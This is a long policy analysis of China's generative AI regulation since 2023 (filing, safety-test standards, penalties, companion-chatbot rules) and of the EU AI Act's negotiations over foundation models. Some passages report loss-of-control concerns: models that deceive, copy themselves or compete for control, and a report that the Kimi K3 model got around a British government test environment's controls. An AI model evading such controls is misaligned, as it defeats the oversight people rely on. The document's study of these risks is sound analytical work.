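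### Who still has to comply

The exemption for research and in-house use helped developers whose models had not yet reached the public and companies that wanted generative AI for their own staff. How much coverage the exemption removed depends on how one reads the draft. In the usual translation, the draft covered research and development as well as public services. Sun and Zeng consider that translation misleading and argue that the Chinese text applied only to companies that also served the public. On their reading, the exemption mainly clarified the rule.

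A hospital that provides a chatbot only to its doctors has no duty under the Interim Measures to improve the accuracy of its answers, although patients would suffer from the mistakes. Sun and Zeng report that an expert opinion on the CAC's social media account also supported leaving the supply of generative AI between organisations outside the rules. Two other sets of rules partly fill this gap. The deep synthesis regulation covers services to businesses as well as to the public. In September 2023, the science ministry and nine other agencies issued trial rules on research ethics. According to Kawashima, these require a second expert review for research on algorithms that can mobilise society, and on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The review requirement does not cover an ordinary office chatbot.

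The narrowing of the security assessment matters less than it first appears. The assessment dates from a 2018 regulation on blogs, chat services and similar platforms, and deals mainly with the spread of harmful information and the loss of control over social mobilisation. The draft applied it to every public generative AI service, while the final text applies it only to those able to influence public opinion, as the seven scholars had proposed. This targets the same duty better at political harm, and the assessment was never a suitable test for other harms, such as dangerous medical advice. Jia and Wang noticed that the new article no longer states that the assessment must come before launch, but it still refers to existing state provisions. The assessment's practical reach depends on which services officials count as able to influence opinion, a matter of filing practice after 2023.

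The draft's real-name checks are an even clearer case of duplication. Jia and Wang welcomed their removal as a major step for privacy and thought that people could technically use the services anonymously. But the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to ask users for their identity, and Kawashima concludes that the deletion changed little where that law applies. Duan and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the deletion: most services offered chat rather than publication, and companies that supply a model through another company's software may be unable to check who is using it. The duty also did more to help the state trace speakers than to protect them, so removing it completely would have given users some privacy and taken a means of control from the authorities.

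### Whether the fines disappeared

Sun and Zeng write that the final text removed all references to fines, and the Library of Congress notes that it dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Both describe the wording accurately, but readers could wrongly conclude that companies no longer face fines.

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in four other laws, which cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Fines under those laws remain available. Only if those laws provide no penalty may regulators issue warnings, circulate criticism or order corrections under the article itself. If the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Crimes and violations of public security rules carry their own penalties.

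Both the draft and the final text first apply the penalties in existing laws. For violations those laws don't cover, the final text dropped the draft's fine and the option of terminating a service. The change therefore affects only duties unique to the Interim Measures, which could include training human annotators and preventing dependence among children. The maximum fine was about 13,920 US dollars, which is trivial for Baidu, and suspension would cost any popular service far more. Losing the fine could still weaken enforcement, because it gave officials an option between a warning and a shutdown. The reduction in penalties is small and fits the general turn towards industry, but no official has given a reason for it.

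The laws behind the first stage can also become stricter without a change to the Interim Measures. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in force since January 2026 allow fines of up to 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the draft Measures.

### What the CAC kept

The final text kept the draft's rules on political content almost unchanged. Services must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of virtues, and must not produce content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The final text also bans content that harms the nation's image or national security. It drops one vague category, content that "may upset economic order or social order", and ties the prohibitions to existing laws. Kawashima thinks this made the prohibitions more predictable.

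The provider also remained responsible for this content. The draft treated companies as producers of whatever their models generated, a new and undefined status. Article 9 of the final text instead uses the established category of "producers of online information content", so a 2019 regulation on internet content applies to them. Companies must sign service agreements with registered users, and Cai and Zhu expect them to use these agreements to pass some risk on to users. They cannot pass on all of it, because the provider remains responsible. Article 4 now applies to users as well as providers. When users break the law, Article 14 requires the company to act against them, keep records and report to the authorities, whereas the draft required it only to suspend or terminate the service.

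The final text also kept some protections for ordinary people. Providers must label generated images and video, handle complaints, and prevent discrimination at every stage from design to service. The draft's Article 4 already listed eight protected characteristics, and the revision added only health, although Jia and Wang describe the final list as much longer. But the government deleted a separate ban on discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex. Neither version had a duty directed at catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a weapon, so the revision could not have crowded one out.

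The new Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Earlier in 2023, the authorities had reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group to stop offering access to ChatGPT on their platforms, and OpenAI did not accept registrations from China in any case. Blocking keeps out chatbots that would answer forbidden questions and also shields Baidu and other leading Chinese companies from their strongest foreign competitors.

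## China since 2023: how the rules have been applied

The Interim Measures left the hardest details to officials. Article 17, for example, requires some public services to undergo a security assessment but does not specify the test or the pass mark, which technical committees and the CAC have since set.

### How a chatbot gets approved

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must make two filings. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, explain that the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to the CAC's provincial office. The generative AI filing takes more work because the company must attach a report on the safety of its service.

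The company writes that report itself or hires an outside assessor, and works from a technical standard. The first one, TC260-003, came out in February 2024 as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats the document as the yardstick for Article 17 assessments. Its national successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers. In an English translation, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the work, which runs roughly as follows:

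1. The company samples each source of training data before and after collecting it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, and 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the mark is 98 per cent.
2. It writes at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke bad answers and puts 1,000 or more of them, chosen at random, to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.
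3. It writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.
4. It checks the service around the model, including complaint channels, controls for parents and a way for users to stop the company training on what they type. Users must reach that switch within four clicks.
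5. It sends the report to the provincial office with the filing. If the filing succeeds, the CAC adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model only has to register the application with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. After launch, the company updates its list of banned keywords weekly and its question banks monthly, and repeats the assessment after an important model change.

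The document is a recommended standard (the T in GB/T), so it is not binding by itself. But officials use it to judge filings, and they act against public services that do not file. In practice, filing works much like licensing, although the term suggests notification.

### What the tests measure

The national standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups and sets minimum numbers for each.

| Risk group | Categories | Test questions | Questions to refuse | Banned keywords |
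|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 180 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 100 | none | none |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 140 | none | none |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | none | none |
| Total of the minimums | 31 | 1,130 | 340 | 2,500 |

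The socialist values group makes up 26 per cent of the categories, 35 per cent of the test questions with a fixed minimum and 64 per cent of the keywords. Three of its eight categories are plainly political (inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and separatism), and they account for 13 per cent of these questions. The other five include terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods, which many governments restrict. Discrimination has the largest share of these questions, at 40 per cent, and accuracy in sensitive uses has the smallest, at under 4 per cent. Companies choose the topics of the remaining questions, so the real proportions will vary.

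A single pass mark covers all 31 risks, so a chatbot can fail every question in one of the smaller groups and still pass. If a company writes only the minimum 40 questions on accuracy, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. The chatbot could get all of these wrong and still score 98 per cent. If it failed every question on socialist values, it would get about 200 wrong and fail the test. The standard does ask for safeguards suited to the risk when a service gives medical information or counselling, but it sets no numerical threshold for them. China therefore has a real requirement that applies to a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but it is weak compared with the tests for political content and discrimination.

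The questions that a model must answer limit excessive caution. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive word. This serves the state, which wants its own account told, as well as users and developers, since a chatbot that refuses everything is useless.

No risk category deals specifically with models that evade human control or help someone build a weapon, though some answers about weapons might fall under terrorism or illegal content. TC260-003 urged companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of models for making biological or chemical weapons. Its successor has no such passage in its requirements or list of risks. Dropping the passage is not a case of crowding out, because the passage set no test that a company could fail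 and no document ties the change to industrial policy. As in 2024, a developer can pass the whole assessment without testing for catastrophic misuse.

About forty organisations drafted the national standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement is poor evidence of industry capture, because companies everywhere help to write technical standards and the main pass marks didn't fall after these companies took part. Enforcement may be the weaker point. The standard calls for companies to obtain consent, or find another legal ground, before training on personal information. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter clauses in an industry that releases models so quickly.

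### Approvals and penalties

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the CAC had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 796 on 28 February 2026. The CAC added 72 services for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), bringing the total to 868. Another 530 applications run on models that had already passed.

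These figures don't show whether the test is easy, because the CAC publishes successful filings but not refusals. Local officials clearly like to see the number rise, however. Beijing officials told a press conference on the city's digital economy that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, as reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's web page *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) lists the city's filed models and user numbers as achievements of the local industry. Guidance may help companies find faults sooner, but an office that guides applicants while its government celebrates the total has something close to a dual mandate, even though no statute gives it one.

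Foreign brands can also get through the filing process. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced seven filings for AI that runs on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. This opening has limits, since several of Samsung's flagship phones will use models from the Chinese company ModelBest.

Penalties have come mainly through campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC began a clean-up of AI applications, aimed at services that had not filed, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. On 6 July it reported that in the first phase officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), removed over six million pieces of content, acted against more than 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source datasets. According to the digest, the CAC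 did not say how many of the 14,000 products were fined, ordered to make corrections or shut down. It named Alibaba, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples of good practice. The filing duty therefore has some force against small operators, but the results do not show how the CAC would treat a leading developer that broke the rules.

People harmed by a chatbot can also go to court. A 2026 opinion of the Supreme People's Court bases liability for generative AI software on fault, so a claimant must show more than harm, as Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The court's commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots. A fault rule burdens developers less than automatic liability would, but it gives them a reason to test for dangers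 that the filing assessment barely covers.

### The law that did not arrive

All these rules rest on ministerial regulations and recommended standards. The State Council, China's cabinet, had planned a broader AI law. Its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and included only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI in its place.

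The idea of a comprehensive AI law returned in 2026. In March the legislature announced further research on AI legislation in its annual report, according to China Daily. In May the State Council's new plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the NDRC, the planning commission, promised to speed up "foundational" legislation. China still had no national AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the Standing Committee passed no AI law, but it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, as listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

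The 2025 plan gave no reason for the retreat. The most obvious possible reason is worry about slowing the industry, because the government was pressing every sector to adopt AI and had just seen DeepSeek catch up with American developers at low cost. Another possible reason is convenience, since the CAC and its partner ministries can issue a narrow regulation within months and replace it when the technology changes, whereas a law would constrain them. Experts also had not agreed on what the law should contain. At least three groups of scholars wrote model laws, and one group's updated draft added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI.

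On this evidence, the delay doesn't count as crowding out. The government published no bill, so there is no earlier text from which a duty could have been dropped, and inertia explains the lack of a law about as well as industrial policy does. The delay still limits penalties, because Chinese ministries can set only modest fines in their own regulations. That probably explains why the 2023 draft capped fines at 100,000 yuan. A national law could set higher ones.

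The eventual law may also promote industry as much as it restrains it. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and mentioned the law while discussing the balance between development and security. That month, the cities of Xiamen and Hangzhou each published draft AI regulations with "industry promotion" in the title. Xiamen's draft has chapters on computing power, innovation and applications, as well as one on safety.

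### What regulators added

While the general law was pending, officials wrote narrower rules. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible or audible label and put a second label in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law of January 2026 raises fines and adds an article on AI. The article provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, and for better risk monitoring and supervision, but puts no new duty on developers.

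The rules on companion chatbots go much further. Five agencies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry, issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and build a relationship with the user. Providers may not design these services to replace real social contact, control users psychologically or encourage dependence. Providers also may not exploit a user's illness or age to induce spending, or collect more personal information than the service needs.

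According to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation, a provider that detects signs of addiction must warn the user with a pop-up or something equally visible, and every user gets a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The service may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving. Providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

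These duties restore much of what the 2023 revision took away when it limited protection against dependence to minors. For almost three years, no specific duty covered adults who used companion services. The new duty is more detailed than the one in the 2023 draft, but it may still not cover people who grow dependent on an ordinary chatbot. Revising the new rules involved a similar trade-off. The final version softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened child protection, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

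In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, whose targets include data leaks and invented facts, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

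### Lenient, cyclical or increasingly cautious

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Chinese AI law is lenient, though observers call it strict. She says the measures for generative AI and the local AI regulations offer the public little protection and mainly serve to signal that the state favours growth and to coordinate officials, investors and companies in support of it. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, but warns that regulators who lag behind the technology may face accidents or even disasters.

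Much of the record since then supports her. Local governments compete over the number of filed models, the general AI law has not been passed, and the CAC has presented the leading developers as examples to follow. But a company must test its chatbot with thousands of questions and complete a filing before the public can use it, which is a heavy burden, and the companion rules protect ordinary users in ways that have little to do with politics. Regulators have been much more lenient about some harms, such as bad medical advice and catastrophic misuse, than about others.

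Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argue instead that control rises and falls with the health of the economy and with how far China's leaders think their AI trails America's. Confident leaders tightened control from 2020 to 2022. They loosened it after ChatGPT appeared and growth faltered, and the softer final text of the Interim Measures fits that change. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made Chinese AI look strong while the economy remained weak, so the two conditions diverged.

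The rules of 2025 and 2026 suggest that technological confidence has counted for more than the state of the economy, since officials added duties while the Politburo was still calling for stronger domestic demand. But an explanation with two causes that can pull in opposite directions will fit almost any outcome. Protecting children and labelling deepfakes may also be popular measures that cost the large developers little, in which case officials would have added these duties regardless of either cause.

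Neither account gives much weight to catastrophic risk, which has received steadily more official attention. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, accepted that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also listed more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and a third version of the framework followed in September.

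The framework is only advice, however, and the assessment a chatbot must pass before public release has no category for this danger. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world, and the following month the model got around the controls of a British government test environment. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and a provincial office that checks answers for banned content would not detect this behaviour.

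## The EU AI Act in 2023: the fight over foundation models

China regulates the services that companies open to the public, whereas the European Union started by regulating how AI is used. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by the harm their use could cause. It would ban a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour. High-risk systems, meaning those put to sensitive uses such as hiring or built into regulated products, would need risk management, testing and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would only need a disclosure that they were artificial, and most other systems would face no new duties.

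This scheme suits single-purpose tools better than large models, which one company trains and thousands of others turn into tutors, legal assistants or recruitment software that the developer never sees. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces how the Council, which represents the member states, changed its position on such models. A 2021 draft covered them only if someone put them to a regulated use. In 2022, under the French presidency, the Council proposed duties for models that might end up in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency extended these to the full set of high-risk duties. A year after ChatGPT appeared, France was among the main opponents of binding rules for such models.

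### Parliament's duties for every foundation model

In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classifying AI systems that write complex text without human oversight, including ChatGPT, as high-risk. Parliament then retreated to a separate, lighter set of duties for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, attributes the retreat to pressure from American companies.

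The new duties formed Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the amendments that Parliament adopted on 14 June by 499 votes to 28. They covered every foundation model, including those that companies give away under open-source licences. Before release, a developer had to:

- show through testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
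- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity;
- reduce energy use, once standards for this existed;
- write instructions for the companies that build on the model, run a quality management system, and enter the model in an EU database.

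Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

The list was long, but its wording gave developers discretion. For example, it mentioned independent experts only as one suitable method of testing. European Digital Rights, a civil society network, thought the article covered too little. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Researchers at Stanford University found that existing developers largely did not meet the article's requirements, especially on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Companies can disclose this information if they choose to, so these duties were more realistic than the Chinese draft's demand for true output. The broad duty to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy was harder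 to define for a model with thousands of unknown uses.

### The three governments' alternative

By the negotiating session of 24 October 2023, Parliament, Council and Commission were nearing a compromise in their closed talks, known as the trilogue. Parliament dropped its demand that every model meet the same full list of requirements. A Council draft of 5 November proposed transparency and copyright duties for all foundation models, plus registration, risk assessment and audits for the most powerful ones, most of them American. On 9 November, in a technical working group of the Council, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

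In a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany proposed an alternative they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document giving a model's size, intended use and limits, along with results from bias studies and security tests. A European body could check the cards, companies could report each other's breaches, and the authority would publish suspected breaches. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period without correcting themselves, the EU could then study the failures and design penalties.

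Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), dismissed the three governments' proposal as lofty principles with no outside check and no sanctions. That is a little unfair, since the proposal did include a possible body to check the model cards. But Bareis was right about sanctions, because a company would have had to break the code several times before anyone began drafting penalties, which might then have taken years to pass.

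The three governments argued that the risks lie in applications and not in the technology, that Europe should not write "un-tested norms" into law, and that data protection and platform laws already applied. They also wanted a framework that fostered innovation "so that European players can emerge". According to DailyAI, Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, likewise told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete in AI's top league. These statements are official evidence of the governments' motives, but only a comparison with the final law can show whether they got what they wanted.

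Their opposition to two tiers is harder to understand, because strict rules for only the large American companies would have favoured European start-ups. According to The Decoder, the governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. They were using the argument that safety rules help companies sell to reject an exemption for their own companies.

### Regulating uses and not models: a test

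Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to ask what happens when a regulator puts safety duties on applications alone. Their players are a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts the model for one use. In the simplest version, where safety is the only feature that matters, the game runs as follows:

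1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer's share is *δ*.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level *β*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀².
4. The specialist raises it to *β*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)². Either company may instead walk away, and then both earn nothing.
5. The product earns *rβ*₁, so a safer product earns more.

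The developer's profit is therefore *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀², and the specialist's is (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

In the paper's main example, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1. If the two companies also split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer invests enough to reach a safety level of 0.25, and the specialist invests enough to raise it to 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

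Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to do all the work. The specialist still goes ahead, since it takes in 0.245 and spends 0.2401. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than it was with no rule. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a floor near the bottom of that range makes the product about a quarter less safe.

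Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak safety floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety. A floor at or above the unregulated level never does. They also show that requirements on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Neither would invest that much voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own effort but shares the revenue with the other. In a larger example that has three specialists and also models performance, a floor on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

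This result counts against the three governments' plan, which put binding duties on uses and very few on models. It also supports Bareis's complaint that the governments were moving the costs from a few large developers to thousands of companies and public agencies downstream. But the governments could reply that the Act's duties for high-risk uses are strict, and the model predicts backfiring only when duties on uses are weak.

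The model assumes that safety is a single quantity and that the specialist can always make up what the developer left out. In practice, a company that builds a tutoring app can't easily remove knowledge of pathogens from a foundation model that somebody else trained, so relying on specialists may work even worse than the model predicts. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and buyers who pay more for safety. But buyers may not pay to prevent catastrophic misuse by strangers, and if developers therefore invest nothing in preventing it, a weak rule can't reduce their investment. Finally, the model includes only one developer and no foreign rival, so it can't show whether duties on foundation models would have held back a European company trying to catch up.

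### The December deal

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise with two tiers, model cards and non-binding codes of practice. Negotiators reached a final deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the resulting law with the two earlier positions. In the Act, a "model with systemic risk" is one of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
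|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | Every model | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Test the model | Every model | Security test results on the model card | Models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing |
| Check training data for bias | Every model | Results of bias studies on the card | Documentation only |
| Publish a summary of training data | Generative models, copyrighted works only | None | Every model, all content |
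| Inform companies that build on the model | Every model | Model card | Every model, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Secure the model against attack | Every model | Through the code of conduct | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | None in Article 28b | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Register or notify | Every model, in an EU database | None | Models with systemic risk, to the Commission |
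| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The three governments lost on two of their main demands, because the Act has two tiers and allows fines. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the fine could exceed 10 billion dollars. The governments did better on codes of practice, which developers may use to show that they comply, but the underlying duties are legally binding. The Act also requires incident reports and a public summary of all training content, neither of which Article 28b required.

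For models without systemic risk, the outcome is closer to what the three governments wanted. Article 53 requires documentation, a copyright policy and the training summary, but exempts open-source models from most of the documentation. Nobody has to assess the model's risks before release. The developer has few duties, while a company that builds a high-risk system on the model has strict ones, which is roughly the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. The developer's duty to inform downstream companies reduces the problem a little, because a company that knows a model's faults can correct them more cheaply.

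*Article 55* adds the stronger duties for models with systemic risk, but it doesn't mention the independent experts Parliament had suggested or the external auditors negotiators had considered in October. Microsoft had asked member states to remove the references to independent experts, and in August 2023 the American government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Neither document proves what influenced the negotiators.

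### Which models are above the line

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

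At first the 10^25 threshold covered almost no one. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote in March that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system in the world above it, although Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in the week of the deal, probably was too. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that the top tier negotiators discussed in October 2023 would have included about ten companies, among them Meta and Amazon. The threshold spared France's domestic champion, Mistral, whose 2023 models were far below it, but it also spared most of Mistral's American rivals, so it is a poor example of a threshold designed to suit one firm.

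The idea of a compute threshold also predates the start-ups' campaign. In April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, a draft of what became Parliament's text, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), already defined "large training runs" as those above a very high threshold of computing resources.

The threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing, so it now covers many more models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, a count that must be well out of date. The first model it places above 10^26, ten times the legal threshold, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

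Mistral has been moving towards the line. Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3, its leading open model of late 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. If the company got a third of that speed in practice, which is a reasonable guess, the whole cluster did about 10^18 a second:

10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

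A four-month training run would therefore have put the model above the threshold of 10^25 operations, while a two-month run would have left it below. This matters a great deal to Mistral because the model is open-source, and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from most documentation requirements. Above it, Mistral would lose that exemption and also have to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. The length of the run will soon matter less, because Mistral announced plans in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. That could power roughly half a million such chips, which would pass 10^25 operations in less than a day if Mistral used them all for training.

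The Commission can raise the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and a higher threshold would exempt many of these models from safety duties again. This could be sensible if models at the old threshold no longer pose unusual risks, or it could quietly crowd out those duties. The Commission's published reasons would have to make clear which is the case.

### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha made their case

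Much of the evidence about the two start-ups' lobbying comes from groups that campaign for limits on corporate influence: Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. They choose material that supports their campaigns, but some of it consists of internal documents. Taylor Wessing, which does not campaign on the issue, also reports that Germany, France and Italy changed course under pressure from their national AI companies.

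In France the central figure was Cédric O, the former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". In 2022, while still in office, he had called for more regulation, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senators criticised his double role, and France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. The group cites no specific meeting in which he broke that ban.

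Mistral had 22 employees and was little more than two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard Macron announce a decision based on it the next.

Germany's Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, a position the German government later took.

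Both founders were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Le Monde it was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to disclosing business secrets. Andrulis called it "fine" and credited a lot of work near the end. Their remarks show that the companies could live with the law, but are not evidence that the companies wrote it. Founders also have reason to sound confident, since they need to reassure customers and investors.

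The companies themselves argued that they were trying to catch up with American developers, who had more computing power, money, data and talent, and that new duties would slow them at a crucial moment. This argument is somewhat persuasive against Article 28b, which put the same duties on a company of 22 people as on Google. It is much weaker against the October compromise, whose strict duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers. The start-ups may have opposed the compromise too because they hoped to join the leaders soon, but this is a guess.

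American companies had made the argument about uses earlier, and they had better access. In autumn 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. On 13 October, Microsoft asked legislators to regulate only the most capable foundation models, a position closer to the final law than the three governments' paper was. Google wanted legislators to reject the top tier. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a 15-million-euro investment in Mistral, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had planned it during the negotiations. No published document shows that they had, but the deal weakened Mistral's claim to offer Europe independence from American technology.

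### How much was lost

The EU lost no safety requirements compared with the law in force in 2023, which had no specific safety duties for these models. The Commission's original proposal had none either. Parliament's text is a more demanding baseline, and possibly an inflated one. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that most of the binding duties in Parliament's text disappeared and only transparency rules remained. That is true of models below the threshold, but developers of models above it must test them and reduce risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, or face fines.

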